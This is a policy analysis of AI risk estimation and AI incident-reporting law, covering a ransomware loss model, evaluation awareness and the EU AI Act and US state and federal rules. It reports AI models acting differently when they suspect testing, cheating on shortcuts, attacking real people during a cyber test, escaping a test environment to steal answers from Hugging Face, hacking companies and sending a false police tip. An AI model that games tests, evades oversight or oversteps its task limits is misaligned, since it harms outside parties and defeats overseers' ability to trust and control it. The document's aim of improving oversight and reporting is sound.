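4. Choose tests that indicate how much a model could help. Murray and colleagues used Cybench, a set of 40 security puzzles, and BountyBench, a set of 40 real software flaws.
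5. Ask experts how each number would change if attackers had a model that could solve a given task. Each expert gives a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and their confidence that the truth lies between those two.
6. Combine the answers by *Monte Carlo simulation*. A computer draws one value from each range, multiplies them, and repeats this many times to get a distribution of yearly losses.

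In symbols, the expected yearly loss is

L = N × A × (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ) × D

where N is the number of attackers, A the attempts per attacker, and D the damage per successful attack. Each p is the probability of completing one stage, given that the attacker completed the stage before.

### A worked example

Suppose criminals use the model behind the city's benefits tool to attack town halls with ransomware, which locks an organisation's files until it pays a ransom. All the numbers below are invented. The last column shows the yearly loss with AI when one input varies across its range and the others stay at their best guesses.

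| Input | Without AI | With AI (best guess) | Share of the increase | Plausible range with AI | Yearly loss across that range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 50 | 60 | 11% | 50–500 | €90m–€900m |
| Attempts per group per year | 20 | 30 | 24% | 20–60 | €72m–€216m |
| Chance of getting in | 20% | 30% | 24% | 20–40% | €72m–€144m |
| Chance of spreading through the network | 25% | 50% | 41% | 40–60% | €86m–€130m |
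| Chance of locking the files | 80% | 80% | 0% | 70–90% | €95m–€122m |
| Damage per successful attack | €500,000 | €500,000 | 0% | €250,000–€1m | €54m–€216m |
| **Expected yearly loss** | **€20m** | **€108m** | **100%** | | |

Without AI, 4% of 1,000 attempts a year succeed, resulting in 40 successful attacks and €20 million of damage. With AI, 12% of 1,800 attempts succeed, resulting in 216 successful attacks and €108 million of damage.

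The inputs are multiplied together, so their shares of the increase are calculated with logarithms. The chance of spreading through the network doubles and the total rises by a factor of 5.4, so that input has the largest share, at log 2 ÷ log 5.4, or 41%. If the developer could stop the model from helping with that stage, the loss would halve to €54 million.

The number of criminal groups is the largest source of uncertainty, although it accounts for only 11% of the increase. Nobody knows whether making the crime easier would attract ten new groups or several hundred. An authority that wanted a better estimate would therefore learn more from the police than from testing the model again.

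The simulation also raises the central estimate. If each range is a 90% interval, symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, and the inputs vary independently, the median loss is about €300 million and the middle 90% of results run from about €66 million to €1.4 billion. The median is well above €108 million because the number of groups could be far above its best guess but only slightly below it. If the authority had set a limit of €100 million in extra losses, the model would be within it using the best guesses (€88 million) but over it using the median (about €280 million).

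Jackson and colleagues note that most current risk models assume their inputs are independent, and that this is rarely justified, since an AI model that is good at writing malware is probably also good at hiding it. If every input moved together, the range would widen to between €14 million and almost €6.5 billion.

### How much the experts disagree

The real estimates show the same pattern as the invented ones. Murray and colleagues found that their experts differed much more over quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage, than over probabilities. This may be partly because a probability can't exceed 100%. Their disagreement over quantities also grew as the test tasks got harder, so these estimates were least certain for the most capable models.

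Only nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts the researchers approached joined the panel. One seems to have ignored the starting figure and gave an estimate with AI that was a third of it. Another gave the same answer for every level of ability.

Those nine people also assessed only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies. For the other scenarios, the researchers had a language model play five different experts and a human expert check its answers for implausible values. In the ransomware scenario, which both groups assessed, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but their quantities were up to 70% lower. These differences multiply, so the human experts' estimates of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times as high as the simulated experts'.

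This makes the comparisons between scenarios fragile. AI available in autumn 2025 raised the estimated risk in seven of the nine scenarios and lowered it in the other two, espionage by states and ransomware attacks on large companies. The simulated experts reasoned that AI tools could mislead skilled attackers. That is possible, but they also gave narrower ranges than the original data, which would lower the average even if AI didn't mislead attackers. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions yet.

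Nobody can check such a model against events the way an insurer checks a flood model against past floods, because the catastrophes in question haven't happened and near misses are poorly documented. Jackson and colleagues add that a model covers only the scenarios someone chose to include, so many current estimates may be closer to a lower bound on the total risk.

### Abilities and behaviour that tests miss

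All of these estimates depend on test results, and it is much easier to show that a model has an ability than to show that it lacks one. A weak prompt or a missing tool can make a capable model look harmless. Short tests can also miss problems. Anthropic reviewed the behaviour of its model Mythos Preview for 24 hours before using it more widely inside the company. The most worrying behaviour appeared only later, in monitored internal use, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*.

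A newer problem is *evaluation awareness*, which Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) defines as the ability to tell testing from real use and adapt accordingly. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reported that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. According to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), in 96% of runs in one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that an evaluator was reading it.

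The model may have behaved differently in fewer than 96% of runs, because a model can consider the possibility of a test and then do what it would have done anyway. A figure from Anthropic's own audits is closer to what a regulator needs. In 43% of the transcripts, the model's internal states suggested that it treated the situation as a test and that this shaped a real choice, up from 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But Anthropic published little about which way the choices changed or by how much, as cheema (2026) rightly complains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Without that information, nobody can correct the test results.

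A model's test results can depend on whether it is told that it is being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a small experiment in an environment that tempts models to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2 took a shortcut in 34% of runs, but in 7% when the prompt began with a sentence saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same sentence lowered the previous version's rate only from 57% to 53%. The work is very tentative, according to peralice, who chose this sentence because it had been the most revealing in earlier work. Still, under a hypothetical regulatory limit of 10%, Fable 5.2 would have failed without the sentence and passed with it.

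A model's awareness that it is being tested could also distort capability tests. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* suggests that a dip in one Claude model's biology trial results may reflect how the model responded to the trial rather than a lack of ability.

Despite this distortion, bad behaviour in a test is still informative. During an AISI cyber test in July 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend that testers treat such behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning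 mentions a simulation. Good behaviour is less reliable evidence, since a model that suspects a test may have a reason to behave well.

Regulators could require developers to run the same test with and without signs that it is a test, and to publish both results. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, argues that testers should also have access to the model's internals. Testers who read only a model's written reasoning can count only the cases where it writes that it may be in a test. The case for access is getting stronger because models can now solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning. In AISI's tests, 凤凰网 reports, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems without written working, including some that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best earlier model could solve only problems that would take about 6 minutes.

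### Rough numbers or verbal levels

With so much uncertainty, a regulator might prefer to call a risk "moderate" or "high" instead of using numbers. Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop had a related worry, that a detailed model built on poor data gives a false sense of accuracy.

The main reply is that verbal levels rest on the same guesses but make them harder to see. Two experts who both write "high" may have losses of €50 million and €5 billion in mind without knowing that they disagree. Murray and colleagues published their estimates partly so that critics could point to the exact number they dispute. Other industries also rely on expert estimates. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) notes that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses them to assess the risks of power plants.

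Some legal limits are already numerical. According to Jackson and colleagues, SB 53 defines catastrophic risk by events that cause more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. A developer that rates its model's risk as "moderate" hasn't said how likely such an event is.

Jackson and colleagues, three of whom also worked on the SaferAI study, argue that several rough models are better than one. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) offers an alternative method, which maps how attackers' abilities and defenders' measures together determine whether a threat crosses a set limit. If two methods disagree about the total loss but rank the same safeguard first, an authority can act on the ranking. Declaring a model safe takes much stronger evidence, because the estimate must then cover the worst plausible case, not just the scenarios someone thought to model.

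The defenders of rough numbers have the better argument, provided the authority publishes the range and not just the middle of it. In the invented example, the independent simulation can't show whether the loss will be €100 million or €1 billion, but it shows the loss will probably be more than three times the €20 million criminals caused in losses without AI. That justifies asking the developer for safeguards, but it is too imprecise to decide how much a town hall should spend on its own defences.

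## Which incidents must be reported, by whom and how fast

Estimates of a model's danger rely on guesswork, partly because authorities hear about few real failures. Mandatory incident reporting can supply some of the missing evidence if it covers the right events and reports arrive in time for someone to act on them. Such requirements are new for general-purpose AI. As of July 2025, only China and the EU had adopted them, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025).

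### What a reporting duty has to settle

Legislators have to decide how serious an event must be before it must be reported. Suppose that in one year the city's tool causes 4 evictions and 400 late payments, and caseworkers catch another 900 wrong flags before any payment stops (the numbers are invented). An authority that requires reports only of evictions gets four, each about a tenant who has already lost a home. If it also requires reports of late payments, it gets about 400, and with near misses about 1,300. Most of the 1,300 would repeat the same facts about the address file, but the authority could learn about the file in the first week.

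The law must also specify whether events before release count. This hardly matters for the benefits tool, which can't hurt a tenant until a city switches it on, but it matters much more for frontier models because their developers are also their first users. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues) describes companies using new models internally for weeks or months before a possible release. Anthropic used Mythos Preview internally for at least six weeks before announcing it. An agent that can reach the internet could harm outsiders during that time.

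Laws differ on who must report an incident. The provider can fix a fault for every customer, but the deployer usually sees the harm first, and the victim may see it before either. The AI Act requires the provider to report, and a deployer that identifies a serious incident must inform the provider immediately and then the authority. The three state laws require only the developer to report, although members of the public may also do so.

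A deadline also needs a starting point, which could be when the event happens, when the company notices it, when the company has good reason to suspect it, or when the company finishes investigating. A deadline that runs from the end of the investigation barely limits the company, because the company decides how long to investigate.

### Serious incidents under the AI Act

DLA Piper (2025) quotes the definition in Article 3(49) of the Act. A *serious incident* is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of these results:

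- a death or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The Act leaves many of these terms undefined or vague, which companies have criticised because they have to build reporting procedures around them.

For the city's tool, the kind of harm could matter more than its size. If the outdated address file mostly affects recent migrants, the wrong flags may be unlawful discrimination, which the provider would have to report even if nobody lost a home. It is less clear whether the provider would have to report an eviction caused by the same file without discrimination. The tenant doesn't own the home, so losing it may not count as harm to property, and the provider might have to report it only if the tenant's health suffered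 seriously. The caseworker's part in the decision doesn't affect whether the provider must report, because the definition includes indirect causes.

Article 73 of the EU AI Act sets the deadlines for reporting serious incidents involving high-risk systems. The provider has at most 15 days, or 10 if someone has died, according to the online guide *EU AI Act Serious Incident Reporting*. *Article 73 Reporting of serious incidents* allows only two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement.

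The start of the 15 days is less clear. The guide counts them from when the provider becomes aware of the incident, and adds that the provider must report immediately once it has established a causal link to its system or a reasonable likelihood of one. According to Taylor Wessing (2025), the 15 days start when the provider is aware of a potentially serious incident and has also established that link or likelihood. If a tenant's lawyer complained to the software company on 1 August 2028 and the company traced the eviction to the address file on 20 August, the deadline would be 16 August on the first reading and 4 September on the second. Since the Act allows an incomplete first report, the company would lose little by keeping to the earlier date.

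Official guidance could settle such questions, but it has been slow to arrive. The European Commission published a draft for comment on 26 September 2025 (*Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025). In a later document on amending the Act, it still listed the guidance as under preparation. Because the high-risk duties have been postponed, the Commission has until December 2027 to finish the guidance before most providers need it.

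The European Commission's draft (2025) leaves out general-purpose models because Article 55 sets a separate duty for them. Providers of models with systemic risk must report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay", a phrase quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. Companies that sign the Code of Practice have 2 days to report a disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm. Article 3(49) doesn't mention cybersecurity breaches, so a company that has not signed the Code could argue that a breach alone is not a serious incident.

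The EU reporting duty for general-purpose models also applies before release, at least in principle. *Recital 115* of the EU AI Act applies it when the "development or use" of a model causes a serious incident. Recitals help courts interpret an EU law but create no duties on their own.

### Critical safety incidents in three US states

California, New York and Illinois use identical definitions of a *critical safety incident*, as Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, point out. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) lists four kinds:

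1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's *weights* (the numbers that training adjusts), alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm.
3. The developer loses control of the model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. The model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

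A *catastrophic risk* is a risk that the model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, committing a crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

The definition excludes risks from information publicly available elsewhere in a similar form, lawful activity by the federal government, and harm to which the model did not materially contribute. A developer might therefore have nothing to report if a terrorist killed 60 people with a recipe that the model had repeated from a public website.

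Only the fourth kind of incident can occur without any harm, and this weakens the laws' shortest deadline. When a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. New York has the same rule, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. If a criminal group stole a model's weights and threatened to use them in an attack, the theft would not be a critical safety incident of the first kind until somebody was hurt, so the 24-hour duty probably wouldn't apply. Any sensible company would call the police anyway, but reporting duties are meant for companies that might not.

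The state laws cover unreleased models, and developers must say in their reports whether the incident involved internal use. Most incidents in testing still fall outside the laws because nobody is hurt.

The deadlines differ more than the definitions. California gives developers 15 days from discovering the incident. The Illinois General Assembly gives them 72 hours from "learning facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that one has occurred. A company would find it harder to delay the Illinois deadline, because the 72 hours start when it learns those facts, even if it hasn't yet concluded that there was an incident. All frontier developers in Illinois have the same duty to report, but the law provides for fines only against large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue.

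New York also has a 72-hour deadline. Its law exempts universities and applies only to models developed or operated at least partly in New York, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026).

| Rule | Who reports | What counts | What it leaves out | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | Provider of a high-risk system | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental-rights obligations; serious harm to property or the environment | Near misses; systems that are not high-risk | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement |
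| AI Act, Article 55, with the Code of Practice | Provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk | The same harms; the Code adds serious cybersecurity breaches | Near misses; models without systemic risk | "Without undue delay"; under the Code, 2, 5, 10 or 15 days |
| California, SB 53 | Frontier developer | Four kinds of critical safety incident | Theft of weights or loss of control that injures nobody; deception in a test designed to elicit it; the exclusions from catastrophic risk | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
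| New York, RAISE Act | Frontier developer | Same as California | Same as California, plus universities and models with no development or operation in New York | 72 hours; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Frontier developer | Same as California | Same as California | 72 hours from reasonable belief; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |

### Federal definitions and bills in the United States

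*Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) explains that no single US federal law requires AI developers to disclose dangerous model behaviour, though other federal and state laws apply to some of the consequences. Public companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors. All 50 states require companies to notify people when a breach exposes certain personal data. But a company that sees alarming behaviour in a test may have no clear duty to tell anyone if the behaviour harms nobody's data or investments.

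In October 2026, the White House's new Super Intelligence Force said that developers must disclose incidents immediately. According to Hoefer, it put Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Department of War, in charge of designing a disclosure process.

The voluntary guidance that NIST, NSA and CISA published the same month does not require harm in its definitions. A *control incident* occurs when one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the policies, controls or security measures an operator uses to limit the task or ensure human oversight. Those limits can be explicit or implicit. It can happen during development, evaluation or use, and it counts even if it affects nobody outside the company. A *control near miss* is an event that did not become a control incident but presented a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

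If an agent got past a block on sending email and wrote to a stranger, that would probably be a control incident. If it found a way around the block but a monitor stopped it before it sent anything, that might be a near miss. Much depends on whether an action counts as "significant". For now each company decides this itself, because the agencies list severity scores for incidents as future work.

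The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), a bill introduced in June and sponsored by Representative Nathaniel Moran, would require developers to report incidents to the Secretary of Commerce. They would have seven days from when they know, or reasonably believe, that a reportable event has occurred. The Secretary would decide which models are covered, based on their capabilities or other thresholds, so the law could apply to a dangerous model trained with little computation.

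The bill's list of reportable events is much wider than the states':

- behaviour in which a model tries to evade oversight, deceive people, resist shutdown or gain unauthorised access
- theft of model weights, or an attempt with a credible prospect of success
- capabilities that could seriously help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons
- evidence that a model can, unprompted, greatly speed up AI research, with possible serious effects on security
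- near misses that would have posed a serious risk to national security or public safety

The Secretary could add other events by regulation. Some reportable events are discoveries about a model rather than incidents. For example, a developer would have to report a model with dangerous hacking abilities even if the model had never attacked anyone.

The near-miss clause applies only when something other than the developer's own safeguards prevented the harm, such as luck or a user's lack of skill. If a monitor stopped a model moments before a serious attack, this clause would not require a report, although the clause on evading oversight often would. The restriction reduces paperwork, but it hides how often a company depends on its last safeguard.

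The bill also has a limited exemption for tests. A developer need not report bad behaviour if it appeared only because of an evaluation designed to elicit it, the model was not in production use, and the behaviour does not indicate what the model would do in deployment. Testers need some exemption, because a lab that tries to provoke a model into lying would otherwise have to report every successful test. But the third condition may be hard to apply because models can often detect tests.

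LegiScan's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) records that the bill was introduced on 25 June and referred to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce. *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), a July bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, starts from the states' definition of an incident but counts theft of model weights and loss of control even without injury. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary by a non-lawyer, reads this as requiring a report within 72 hours whenever a model breaks out of its test environment.

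### The Hugging Face incident under each definition

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped a closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a public platform for AI models and datasets, to get the test answers. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July. Five days later, OpenAI announced that the agents were its own and ran on two of its models, one of them unreleased.

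Of the three state laws, only California's was in force. The incident injured nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage, which rules out the first three kinds of critical safety incident. Arnold and Llerena therefore go through the fourth kind one element at a time.

It is uncertain whether the agents were deceptive. They bypassed restrictions and used stolen answers, but they may just have tried every available way of completing the task, and the public evidence in July didn't show whether they had tried to hide what they did. The exemption for tests probably doesn't apply, because OpenAI had designed the test to elicit hacking but apparently not an attack on a real company. The hardest element to meet is "materially increased catastrophic risk". The incident showed that the agents were capable, but it caused limited damage and fell far short of mass injury.

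California officials said that the incident did not meet the threshold for mandatory reporting, according to GovAI. That is a reasonable reading of the statute, but the problem with the test is that a developer must decide what an incident reveals about catastrophic risk before it has to tell the state anything. As Arnold and Llerena argue, reports are meant to produce that kind of information, so the law should not require a company to have it first.

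OpenAI notified the EU's AI Office, but lawyers and policy analysts disagree about whether it had to. Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, note that the incident did not involve death, injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of fundamental rights or serious harm to property, so the Act's definition of a serious incident arguably doesn't cover it. The European Commission has said that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but its guidance is not binding. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, also doubts that the Act required a report. Herbosch (2026), writing with Hannes Bastians in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that it did, but warns that future incidents may not be reportable.

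OpenAI had signed the Code of Practice, so it had a stronger reason to report than a company that had not. But the Code can't widen the definition in the Act. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that legal experts also question how far the EU's powers reach when models cross from tests into real systems. The AI Office considered OpenAI's disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation, which may produce a clearer answer.

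| Rule | Reportable? | Deciding point |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | No, according to state officials | No injury, and doubtful evidence of increased catastrophic risk |
| New York and Illinois | Probably not, if their laws had been in force | Same definition as California's |
| AI Act, Article 73 | No | The agents were not a high-risk system with duties in force |
| AI Act, Article 55, with the Code | Disputed | Whether a cybersecurity breach alone is a serious incident |
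| US federal guidance | It fits the definition of a control incident, but reporting is voluntary | The agents broke the operator's limits without instruction |
| Moran's bill, if it were law | Probably, within 7 days | Unauthorised access that the test was not designed to elicit |
| FRONTIER Act, if it were law | Probably, within 72 hours | Loss of control counts without any injury |

Reporting under the two bills would also depend on whether they covered the models involved, but most of the answers in the table depend on whether a rule requires harm. California would not have received a report even if its deadline had been 72 hours instead of 15 days.

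### Three separate delays

After an incident, a company needs time to detect it, tell the people affected and tell the state. Other incidents in 2026 had delays at different stages, and each kind of delay needs a different remedy.

In July, an Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic detected this in late September and told the police in early October, Hoefer reports. The police criticised the delay of roughly two months. Most of the delay came before Anthropic detected the tip, and a reporting deadline could not have shortened that part. If the model had sent the tip on 20 July, and Anthropic had found it on 25 September and told the police on 5 October (invented dates), 67 of the 77 days would have come before detection. A requirement to tell the police within 72 hours of detection would have shortened the delay by 7 days, while regular checks of the model's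 logs might have shortened it by two months.

According to Fischer and Presta, OpenAI discovered that one of its agents had breached the Australian government's Medicare statistics portal but waited a month to tell the government. It then emailed a general public inbox. OpenAI later apologised and said it should have shared its preliminary findings instead of waiting to complete its investigation. A 72-hour deadline would have cut the wait by about 90% if the clock had started when OpenAI discovered the breach rather than when it finished investigating.

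The Australian government was both the victim and the state, but these are usually different parties. The duties in the first table all concern telling an authority, and none requires OpenAI to tell a hacked company, which may be the only party able to change its passwords in time. State data-breach laws fill part of this gap, but only when certain personal data leaks. In the federal guidance, coordinating with affected parties, notifying the government and informing the public are three separate practices, so a company can't assume that doing one covers the others.

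Public disclosure can take the longest. Google waited nearly two months to disclose that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside lab's test. Fischer and Presta note that Google did so only when the *Wall Street Journal* asked for a comment. According to Soares, the model had found information online and guessed login details that it treated as within the scope of the test. An agent can therefore break into a real company while appearing to follow its instructions, which makes the incident harder for a monitor to recognise.

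Independent security researchers found that OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May and had tried to exploit a recently discovered flaw. They reported this in September. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* says a European Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI had not filed a formal incident report. The AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with the company.

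OpenAI gave a different account, saying that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it could not confirm the alleged attempts to exploit flaws. If that is right, there may have been no serious incident to report. The company also filed no report about a German-language website that its agents had used as an improvised discussion forum. Euractiv suggests that OpenAI may interpret "serious incident" fairly narrowly, since it reported only the Hugging Face breach, apparently the most serious of the three. The law is vague enough to allow that interpretation.

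These incidents are a reason to let outsiders report too. The researchers could describe what happened at RubyGems without waiting for OpenAI to decide whether it was serious. The federal guidance also advises companies to set up channels for affected third parties to contact them. Such a channel could also have helped with the false tip, if the police had been able to tell that it came from an AI model.

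### Whether to include near misses and internal use

GovAI recommends that mandatory reporting cover near misses and incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use. It bases its case largely on the Hugging Face breach, which fell below California's threshold. GovAI points out that the public has learned about the recent incidents only from independent researchers, government evaluators, AI companies' own disclosures and the companies that agents breached. An authority that relies on such disclosures learns only of incidents that someone happened to find or chose to publish, which may not be the most dangerous.

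Near-miss reports are especially useful when the harm they warn of is rare and severe. Suppose one in 200 escapes from a test environment leads to serious damage (an invented figure). If the law requires reports only of damage, the authority will not hear about most of the first 200 escapes, and the same fault may have appeared dozens of times at several companies before the first report. The city's tool causes smaller harms more often, so the authority would learn about the address file fairly soon even without near-miss reports.

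The argument for reporting incidents from internal use is that developers' own staff may run the most capable models with the fewest restrictions. For its test, OpenAI had turned off the classifiers that block high-risk cyber activity so that it could measure what the agents could do. Arnold and Llerena expect the gap between internal and public models to grow as companies use AI to speed up their own research. They want reports to cover whatever would most change the government's or the public's understanding of the risks, such as unexpected behaviour, advanced abilities in biology or hacking, and security failures. That is a sensible aim but a poor legal test on its own, because two companies could disagree about what is surprising. Arnold and Llerena therefore also want an agency to have the power to define and revise the details.

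The main objection is that broad definitions would produce too many reports. Suppose a company's agents carry out a million tasks a day, as in the earlier example about storing logs, and one task in 10,000 breaks some limit. That makes 100 events a day, or 36,500 a year. If an official needs an hour for each report and works 1,760 hours a year, one company's reports would occupy about 21 officials. They might well miss a serious report among thousands about minor events, such as an agent opening the wrong folder. If only one event in 500 gets past a security control or reaches someone outside the company, requiring separate reports for just those events would produce 73 a year, which is less than two weeks' work for one official. These numbers are invented, but they show why a duty to report near misses needs a severity threshold.

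Reporting also takes staff away from the emergency. Engineers still trying to stop an agent should not have to spend the first day writing a full account. Arnold and Llerena suggest a simple notice first and a more thorough report once the company has resolved the incident or officials ask for it. They would allow slower reporting even for events like the Hugging Face breach, and keep the fastest deadlines for the few incidents that need an immediate response from the police or others. Moran's bill would similarly direct the Secretary of Commerce to minimise ambiguity, duplication and undue burden.

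A company can also reduce its reports by monitoring less closely, which is a harder problem. If every near miss that a monitor catches leads to paperwork and awkward questions, the easiest response is to weaken the monitor. Arnold and Llerena see a similar danger in rules that apply only when a company carries out a risk assessment, and they propose minimum requirements for the assessment. The same solution would work here, with the law requiring a basic level of monitoring before it requires reports of the findings.

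With those safeguards, GovAI's proposal is better than the current state laws, which can leave an authority uninformed until people are hurt. Companies should file a separate report for each escape that reaches an outside system, each theft of model weights and each near miss in which only luck prevented serious harm. They could report only totals for lesser events, every three months. Large developers in California already submit summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models on that schedule by default.

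## What a report contains and what happens after it arrives

A company that must report an incident within 72 hours or 15 days will often have to do so before it knows what went wrong. The form needs room for facts the company learns later, and the authority needs staff who can find facts the company leaves out.

### Which fields the form needs

Two published lists of fields for AI incident reports are detailed enough to copy. CSET's *AI Incidents* (Dixon and Frase, 2025) draws nine components from about a dozen AI databases and documents, and compares them with reporting systems in transport, healthcare and cybersecurity. The OECD's *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) narrows 88 possible fields from four existing frameworks to 29. Ten of these appeared in at least three of the frameworks, and the other 19 filled gaps.

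| Information | Dixon and Frase | Perset and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Event | Incident or near miss; start and end dates; place | Title and description (compulsory); date; country |
| Type of harm | Seven types, from physical to psychological | The same seven types (compulsory); amount of harm |
| Cause | Technical factors and other factors, recorded separately | How the AI system relates to the incident (compulsory); role of the model, its training data or misuse |
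| Severity | Seven factors, including duration and whether anyone can put the harm right | One of five levels, from "hazard" to "disaster" (compulsory) |
| System | Documents describing the system, the model and the training data | Name and version; task; autonomy; how widely organisations use it |
| People | Provider and deployer; who was affected, and whether they used the system themselves | Person reporting (compulsory); developer or deployer; groups affected |
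| Evidence | Safeguards in place before the incident | Supporting material (compulsory); steps to reproduce the incident |
| Response | Actions taken; ethical impact | Actions taken |

Perset and colleagues designed their form for anyone to use, including members of the public, so only seven of the 29 fields are compulsory. The name of the AI system, the organisation behind it, the date and the country are all optional. That suits a tenant, who may not know that software was involved. But a company knows the name of its own product, and an official can't look the system up in a register without it. An authority that adopts the OECD's list should make those fields compulsory for companies, which the framework allows. Dixon and Frase instead give companies the full list and the public a shorter form.

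The severity field is a weakness of the OECD's form because a company that has to choose between "incident" and "serious incident" on the first day has a reason to choose the milder term. Dixon and Frase would instead collect facts such as how long the harm lasted and how many people it affected, so that the authority can rate the severity. They leave the rating method to later research.

Their separate fields for technical and other causes are also worth copying. In the city, a payment is wrongly stopped partly because an address file is outdated and partly because caseworkers have ten minutes per claim. If the form had space for only one cause, the software company and the city would probably each blame the other.

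Dixon and Frase want companies to attach a *model card*, a standard summary of what a model is for and how its developer trained and tested it. The card describes the model in general, but an investigator also needs to know what it did on a particular day. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) points to records of how users interacted with the system, what agents did and who changed the agents' permissions, as well as organisational records, such as who approved a design change. Neither list has a field for where the logs are and whether the company has stopped deleting them. An authority should add one, because logs, unlike model cards, may be gone within a year.

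The European Commission published a draft form for high-risk systems with its 2025 guidance and is trying to align it with the OECD's framework. Shared fields would let a company reuse its answers in several countries and let authorities compare them.

### A report on the benefits tool

Suppose a tenant's lawyer tells the software company on 1 August 2028 that the city wrongly stopped the tenant's housing benefit, and that the tenant has since lost their home. The company files a first report that day and completes it over the following weeks. The details below are invented.

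| Field | Final entry | Known on day one? |
|---|---|---|
| What happened | Tool flagged valid claims and the city stopped payments | For one tenant |
| System | Fraud tool, version 5.1, used by the city | Yes |
| Person reporting | Provider, after a complaint from a tenant's lawyer | Yes |
| Dates | First wrong stop 6 March, last 4 August | For one tenant |
| People affected | 38 tenants, none of whom used the tool themselves | No |
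| Type of harm | Economic; possible discrimination against recent migrants | Economic harm only |
| Severity | 37 late payments and one eviction | The eviction only |
| Technical cause | Address file not updated since December 2027 | No, found on 20 August |
| Other causes | Caseworkers approved 36 of the 38 stops within two minutes | No, needs the city's logs |
| Safeguards in place | Caseworker check; right to appeal | Yes |
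| Response | City released the payments and now updates the file weekly | No |
| Evidence | Logs at the company and the city; deletion suspended | Yes |

Four of the twelve entries are complete on the first day. If the form required a cause, the company would have to guess, and it might then defend its guess. "Not yet known" should therefore be a valid answer, and each later entry should have its own date. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* also suggests letting companies amend their first reports of severe incidents.

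The evidence field is urgent because the city only has to keep its logs for six months. In early September, less than three weeks after the company found the cause, the city could delete its log of the first wrong stop.

It is also unclear whether the 38 cases count as one incident or 38. Sidhu and colleagues list how to count repeated failures as an unsolved problem. One report listing all 38 cases is more useful to an investigator than 38 separate reports, because the shared cause is easier to see.

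### Seven choices for the system that receives reports

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* reviews nine US industries, from nuclear power to pesticides, and describes reporting systems in terms of seven design choices. Its main finding is that few systems achieve both the policy goal of helping people learn from failures and that of holding someone responsible for them. A caseworker who might lose their job over a mistake won't report it to the body that can punish them.

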